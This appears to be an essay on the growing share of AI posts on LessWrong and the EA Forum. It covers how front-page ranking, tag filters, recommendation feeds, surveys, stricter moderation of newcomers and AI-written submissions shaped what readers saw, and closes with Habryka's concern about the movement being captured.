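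The Alignment Forum was still running under its old name in November 2026. Its page for newcomers, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, recommended the same four introductory series as in 2021. One reader who followed that advice in late 2021 started with the first series and found it a confusing introduction. Another complained that the page had nothing on interpretability, which has since become one of the largest AI subjects on LessWrong. A member of the team had agreed that the page needed updating and planned to spend more time on the forum soon. The outdated page suggests that the Alignment Forum has not been a priority, though it is weak evidence about the quality of the research posted there.

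### The EA Forum's separate section

The EA Forum has the same kind of tag filter but went further in separating one type of post. Its "Community" tag covers discussion of the effective altruism movement itself, such as its conferences and organisations. The forum's team thought these posts gathered too much karma because everyone could understand them, so it ranked them lower by default. *Follow and filter topics* (2022) explains that the team had been subtracting a fixed number of points, but this penalty had weakened considerably as posts in general came to earn more karma. The team switched to a percentage, set at 50% for new accounts and logged-out visitors. A 200-karma post that would have ranked as 175 after losing 25 points now ranked as 100. LessWrong's 10-point boost would weaken in the same way if typical karma scores rose.

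In 2023 the EA Forum moved Community posts out of the main list and into their own section. People had complained for more than a year that the forum fixated on certain discussions. Someone who worked on the change later said it was meant to stop those discussions from crowding out others, and thought the section was probably still good overall. But it has remained unclear which posts belong there. One user noticed that an opinion piece arguing that AI safety was training too many researchers had gone into Community, while a post calling for more recruitment had not.

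AI posts did not get the same treatment. In *Why is almost every post on the front page about AI safety?*, a user who wanted to read about global health asked for a "separate shame bin like the Community tab". A moderator warned the user for rudeness and pointed to the global health tab and the "Customize feed" button, which can hide AI posts. Another user thought the moderators didn't need to act because posts on other subjects still had a fair chance of being seen.

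That is a reasonable test for LessWrong too. The argument for separating Community posts was partly that they got more votes than they deserved. But LessWrong's technical AI posts often get few votes and sink quickly, so moving them would remove a lot of posts but might change the top of the front page much less. The EA Forum has also tried relying less on votes, by launching an experimental homepage of posts chosen by its staff alongside the usual ranking (*The featured page*).

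### The front page since 2024

LessWrong's later changes were mostly about the age of posts. In April 2024 Ruby complained that the Hacker News formula showed people almost only recent posts, although the most important posts for a newcomer were unlikely to be from the past week or two. The team began testing personal recommendations, using an outside company's software that learned from what each user had read and voted on.

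In the first results, people in the test group clicked on posts 20–30% more often than other users, but the team found that the software was achieving this by recommending the most clickbait-like posts on the site. The team then made the recommendations rotate faster and required half of them to be more than a year old, 30% between a month and a year old, and 20% newer. People clicked less, but the team preferred the result.

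In June 2024, the team made a mixed list the default frontpage for logged-in users (*Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*). Half of the list comes from Latest Posts and half from recommendations, so about a quarter of the whole list should be more than a year old. These older posts could bring back some of the variety from before AI dominated the site. But the recommendations are based on each reader's reading history, so someone who reads mainly about AI will probably get more of it. After the change, the Rationality and World Modeling boosts directly affect only half of the default list, because they belong to the Latest Posts ranking.

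Those boosts were still in place in June 2024, and the team does not seem to have announced their removal since, though it is unclear whether they are still worth 10 points. The tabs were still there in the winter of 2025–26, when a user wrote in *Open Thread Winter 2025/26* (2025) that they hated every tab and wanted the front page to use the filters they had set up on the archive page. In September 2026 the *LessWrong FAQ* still gave the Hacker News formula for Latest Posts and said that Alignment Forum posts appeared automatically on LessWrong. It is a poor guide to the rest of the front page, because it described a list of recent comments that the team had since replaced with a personalised feed. The FAQ, first published in 2019, also still included Ruby's remark about "advocating strongly" for an easy way to filter out Alignment Forum posts.

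Newcomers can read on LessWrong's welcome page that they can change the weight of each tag, but few are likely to do so. When the team introduced the personalised feed in *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]* (2025), it acknowledged that very few users adjust their settings, even when they would like the result more. So for most readers, the balance of subjects on the front page depends on the team's defaults.

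## Effects on readers, newcomers and the quality of argument

In 2022 Arnold feared that people with other interests would see a front page full of AI posts and leave. Several people who commented on his post *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* were reading less, but some had reasons he hadn't listed.

One commenter knew enough about AI that most of the AI posts looked familiar at a glance. Most LessWrong posts don't cite earlier work the way academic papers do, so the commenter couldn't tell whether a writer had a new idea, was explaining an old one better, or had unknowingly reinvented one. The commenter skipped almost all of the AI posts and visited the site less. A tag filter doesn't help, because it hides the good AI posts too. The commenter wanted a stronger norm that people writing AI posts say what earlier work they build on, which would probably mean fewer and better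 posts. Another commenter had thought for years about a standard format for alignment posts, like the one journals use, but wasn't sure it would improve the posts enough to be worth the extra work for writers.

AI posts frightened other readers. One, who had no technical background, said that discussion of AI caused them severe anxiety. Hiding the AI tag hadn't kept all of it out, and they were close to blocking the whole site despite liking most of its other posts. When someone suggested joining the people working on the problem, the reader replied that this would mean risking the family's livelihood to be anxious all the time. A second reader often found AI posts "actively extremely upsetting". A single post can be enough to upset readers like these, so a modest cut in AI's share of the front page would do little for them.

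### Writers who went quiet

There is less evidence about writers. Besides the commenter who felt skittish about posting on other subjects, the clearest case is the writer in the December 2023 feedback thread who had spent years on a successor to the Sequences. This writer used to post strange ideas on LessWrong immediately, but now held back for fear of a discouraging reception. The writer disliked much of the alignment discussion and felt its effects even with the tag hidden, but mainly blamed the cooler reception on the community's age, reasoning that every community's radical ideas eventually become dogma. The writer was also drawn to the larger audience on YouTube.

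People can easily blame AI posts for a user's silence when the cause is something else. In the 2022 thread, someone asked a user who hadn't posted much for months whether the AI posts were the reason, and the user said it was just personal circumstances.

### Readers who were content

Hiding the AI tag worked well for some people. One participant in the December 2023 thread had hidden it after about five posts on alignment and sometimes forgot that anyone used LessWrong for AI. Another had set the tag to −100 and still liked the site. In 2022, a member who had joined a few weeks earlier and knew little about AI had slightly more trouble finding rationality posts but didn't feel any less welcome.

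These comments show that some readers have had each experience, but not how common each one is. People with strong feelings are more likely to comment, and anyone who has already left probably won't see the thread. Both threads also asked people what they thought of the site, which invites complaints. One reader pointed out that the site can seem to get worse even if its standard hasn't changed, because newcomers first work through years of the best old posts and then have to wait for new ones.

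A commenter in 2022 suggested a better measure, which was to group users by when they joined and track what share of each group returns every week. If the older groups were shrinking faster than before, that would suggest long-standing readers were getting less from the site. But the commenter thought people who had joined in the past year probably preferred the new mix of posts, so winning back the older groups might mean losing the newer ones. The team does not seem to have published such figures.

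### What the surveys asked

LessWrong's community surveys reach more people than the comment threads. The 2023 survey, which had 558 responses, asked whether it had been good for the world that LessWrong had become "extremely heavy in AI alignment content" over the previous three years. The 452 people who answered this question gave an average of 6.7 on a scale from 1 (no) to 10 (yes). Sixty per cent chose 7 or higher, and 20% chose 4 or lower.

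This is the best evidence that most active users approved of the change, but the question was about the world rather than the site. Someone who skips every AI post could still answer 9 because they think alignment research is important. Like the threads, the survey largely missed people who don't use LessWrong, because about three-quarters of respondents found it there. AI content was a common answer to the questions about the best and worst things about the site.

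The 2024 survey had only 279 responses, which may not mean that readers were leaving. The organiser, who posts as Screwtape, mostly blamed having publicised it less during a busy December. Screwtape, who ignores most of the AI posts, had added questions about how people use language models, but these provide little evidence of whether readers want to read about AI.

Screwtape opened the next survey in December 2025 and planned to keep it open until at least 7 January 2026. When a reader asked in the comments on *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) why the survey had nothing on language models, Screwtape said those questions had been cut for length. LessWrong's list of survey posts, *Surveys*, still showed no results from the survey in June 2026.

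### Stricter rules for newcomers

LessWrong's traffic doubled in the year to spring 2023. The team wrote in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023) that many new users seemed to have come because they wanted to discuss AI rather than because they shared the site's standards of argument. This had been happening for a few years but had become much more extreme in the previous few months.

The announcement contained two definite changes, both due within about a day. New users would need somewhere between 1 and 10 karma points before they could vote. Their comments would also stay hidden until a moderator approved them.

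The team also began rejecting more first posts. Until then, moderators had often approved a weak post and then downvoted it. Ruby explained the change as a trade-off in which a higher bar leads moderators to reject more good posts but accept fewer bad ones. A site with few newcomers can absorb some bad posts, but if ten times as many people arrive, it may have to turn away more good posts to avoid being swamped by bad ones.

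First posts about AI faced a higher bar than most because there were so many of them. In their notes, the moderators told newcomers to learn the basic arguments first, including Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's response to it. They advised anyone whose post had fallen short to read for about 16 hours, spend another four thinking about one unanswered question, and then write up the result. They wrote that they were happy to lose people who seemed confused about AI and wouldn't put in 20 hours of work.

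Other measures were still proposals:

- **Rate limits.** Arnold suggested limiting new users to one comment a day and one post a week. Upvotes would quickly lift the limit, and downvotes could tighten it to one comment a month. A colleague was less optimistic, worrying that it would interrupt good conversations.
- **A public list of rejected posts.** The team wanted outsiders to be able to check its decisions. It tried a quick version, gave up after five minutes because it was too awkward, and planned to build a proper one.

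Both ideas later took effect in some form. By December 2023 LessWrong was limiting how often people could post based on the karma of their recent contributions. One user had hit the limit after 20 comments in discussions where hardly anyone voted, and then started commenting on popular posts to collect upvotes. The limit rewards people for joining the busiest conversations, which is a bad incentive on a site where AI already gets so much attention. The public list of rejected posts was running by 2025.

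### Does screening keep out good critics?

The announcement admitted that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism". A commenter who worked in academia argued that LessWrong users resent academics for ignoring people without the right credentials, but were now doing the same to newcomers. The commenter said a high bar would deter the many newcomers who don't know LessWrong's standard texts but know other relevant things. The commenter added that those texts were long, scattered and often out of date, and that explaining an assumption to an outsider is a good way to find its flaws.

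A member of the team replied that it depended on numbers. A large community can explain itself to a few newcomers, but it would harm LessWrong if half its posts ignored everything its members had already worked out. In a draft guide for rejected authors, Ruby wrote that the team tried hard not to reject posts merely for disagreeing. The guide advised critics to address the reasons people hold a view as well as the view itself.

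Another commenter wanted the rules to distinguish valuable challenges to basic assumptions from questions that can look similar but aren't valuable, such as asking why people can't just unplug a dangerous computer after others have spent hundreds of hours on that question. Ruby thought the draft already covered this, but someone else argued that a person with a new and good argument shouldn't have to acknowledge everything written before it. The reply was that people can't know their argument is new unless they know the old ones.

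That is usually true, but an argument can be new even if its author doesn't know it. Moderators also have to recognise good criticism of views they hold themselves, which is harder. The public list helps because anyone can check it for mistakes, but it can't include experts who read the rules and decided not to post.

Some people wanted an even higher bar. One user wanted to require newcomers to know 80–100% of the Sequences, and expected to comment more if the conversation improved. Another preferred to let weak posts through and downvote them, because most posts already got almost no comments. A new user whose early posts had done badly said that outright rejection would have been kinder than slowly accumulating downvotes.

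### AI-written submissions

By mid-2025, according to Arnold, the moderators were seeing 10 to 20 new users a day submit posts claiming they had discovered some emergent, self-aware process while talking to a chatbot. Much of the writing looked AI-written. A colleague counted closer to eight a day on average over the previous month, not including comments, up from less than one in the past.

One reader suspected that chatbots were sending these people to LessWrong, and spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish such a discovery. All of them suggested LessWrong, among other places. The test was brief, but the result could plausibly explain why so many people with the same story chose the same forum.

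Eight months later, Arnold was seeing fewer of these posts and more that resembled real research. A typical author had spent months running machine-learning experiments with ChatGPT and used the right technical terms, but didn't explain why the results should matter. The newer kind took longer to judge, and the team disagreed about whether a couple were legitimate.

The team was by then building a new text editor with a block for AI-written passages. Arnold intended to require authors to put all AI-written text in these blocks. Posts made up entirely of such text would usually fall below the site's standard, and moderators could remove them from its lists case by case.

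One commenter objected that text should be judged by its quality, not by who or what wrote it, and added an AI-written version of the objection to show how much time using AI would have saved. Arnold found that version emptier than the original, and another reader lost focus while reading it. After rereading it, the commenter agreed and conceded that AI authorship was a fair proxy for low quality, though probably not for long.

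Most of this material never reaches ordinary readers, so it doesn't explain AI's share of the posts they see, but it does take up moderators' time. Arnold's impression was that the team looked at about 30 new users each morning and rejected most of them for AI-written text.

### What karma rewards

Participants in the December 2023 thread also complained about what readers upvoted. One thought it was far too easy to earn high karma with a mediocre post about AI, even on the Alignment Forum. A software developer said that many of the technical posts were impossible for an ordinary programmer to assess, and wondered whether others upvoted them just because the subject seemed important. The developer no longer felt able to recommend LessWrong in good faith as a source of rational thinking, because they couldn't tell whether so much of it was right or wrong.

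The developer's worry is plausible, but it doesn't seem to apply to AI posts in general, since many of the technical ones get few votes. It may still apply to the AI posts that get many votes. To find out, someone would have to ask specialists to rate posts without seeing their scores.

Karma is a poor measure of quality partly because users disagree about what a vote means. In the 2022 thread, one user admitted to downvoting AI posts more readily because there were too many of them. Another objected that correct proofs in harmonic analysis wouldn't deserve downvotes just for being numerous. A third defended the practice, arguing that people should vote for what they want to see more of, because otherwise the site could fill up with posts that nobody likes but everyone thinks someone else might like.

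If people vote that way, a high score may show little more than that a post has an audience. LessWrong has a separate agreement vote for comments but not for posts, so readers who like a post's conclusion can only show it through karma. People with a lot of karma also have stronger votes. One participant in the feedback thread thought this gave users focused on extinction risk too much say over the front page.

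The most serious complaint was that LessWrong had become factional. One participant thought people had once used the site to work out what was true, but that many posts were now written to help one group beat another. The participant said a growing share of senior users wrote manifestos and seemed impossible to persuade, but declined to give examples. Another reader, who doubted that advanced AI would inevitably kill everyone, felt that people used to treat doubters as possible allies and now saw them as not worth talking to. Arnold has also called the site's debates about AI "pretty tribal and bad on multiple sides".

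Other participants had the opposite impression. One who used LessWrong for professional work on alignment thought its civility and rigour made it far better than academia. None of these accounts compares AI debates with debates on other subjects, or with arguments on LessWrong before 2022.

### Habryka's fear of capture

In *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* (2026), Habryka worries about the future of the whole movement around LessWrong. He argues that capable people often do harm by uniting others behind a good cause and then losing control of what they have built. In one of his parables, a scientist's discovery founds a new field. Many researchers join, and some publish flashy results on easy, related problems. Nobody feels responsible for stopping them, and twenty years later the original problems are still unsolved.

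He sometimes thinks about quitting. He writes that his friends can't see why because they compare having LessWrong, effective altruism and AI safety with having none of them, while his alternative is many small, separate groups that would achieve less but wouldn't all fail together.

In the comments Habryka applied this to LessWrong, which he didn't think was "that defensible". It has no formal membership, and he would be surprised if in ten years it still roughly matched the culture he wants. He could hardly think of an online community that had stayed true to its founders' aims. Someone suggested Wikipedia, but he thought it had strayed from those aims about ten years earlier.

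He gave AI safety as an example, estimating that more than half of the field's talent works at frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced AI. He thought those companies' incentives therefore strongly influenced how hard people in the field believe alignment is. He wrote that it might be better for existing academic fields to study the problem separately, even with worse methods, because they would be harder to capture.

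One commenter thought Habryka had this backwards, since conquerors usually divide their opponents before taking them over. Habryka replied that a loose movement follows whoever has the most prestige at the time but has no institutions that could resist a bad leader. He would prefer either less influence or more structure, such as formal membership, journals or something like courts.

Others thought Habryka was too gloomy about the website. One said LessWrong seemed at worst to be getting duller, a fairly harmless way to decline. Another argued that if the site depends too much on Habryka, he should share power rather than quit. A third thought LessWrong could safely depend on him because it only needed to last until AGI arrived. Habryka's own median estimate put "truly transformative AI" about seven years away, and he thought it would be reckless to plan only for the next five.

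None of this is direct evidence about whether LessWrong has too many AI posts, because the share of posts about AI does not determine whether laboratories shape opinion on a forum. But if most of a site's members write and argue mainly about AI, pressure on opinion about AI will affect more of what they say.

One commenter suggested a system with an open level and a higher level that people could join only if gatekeepers promoted them, and noted that the Alignment Forum already works a bit like this. That might protect the quality of discussion. But if Habryka is right about where the field's talent works, many of the people best qualified to join the higher level would be employees of frontier laboratories.
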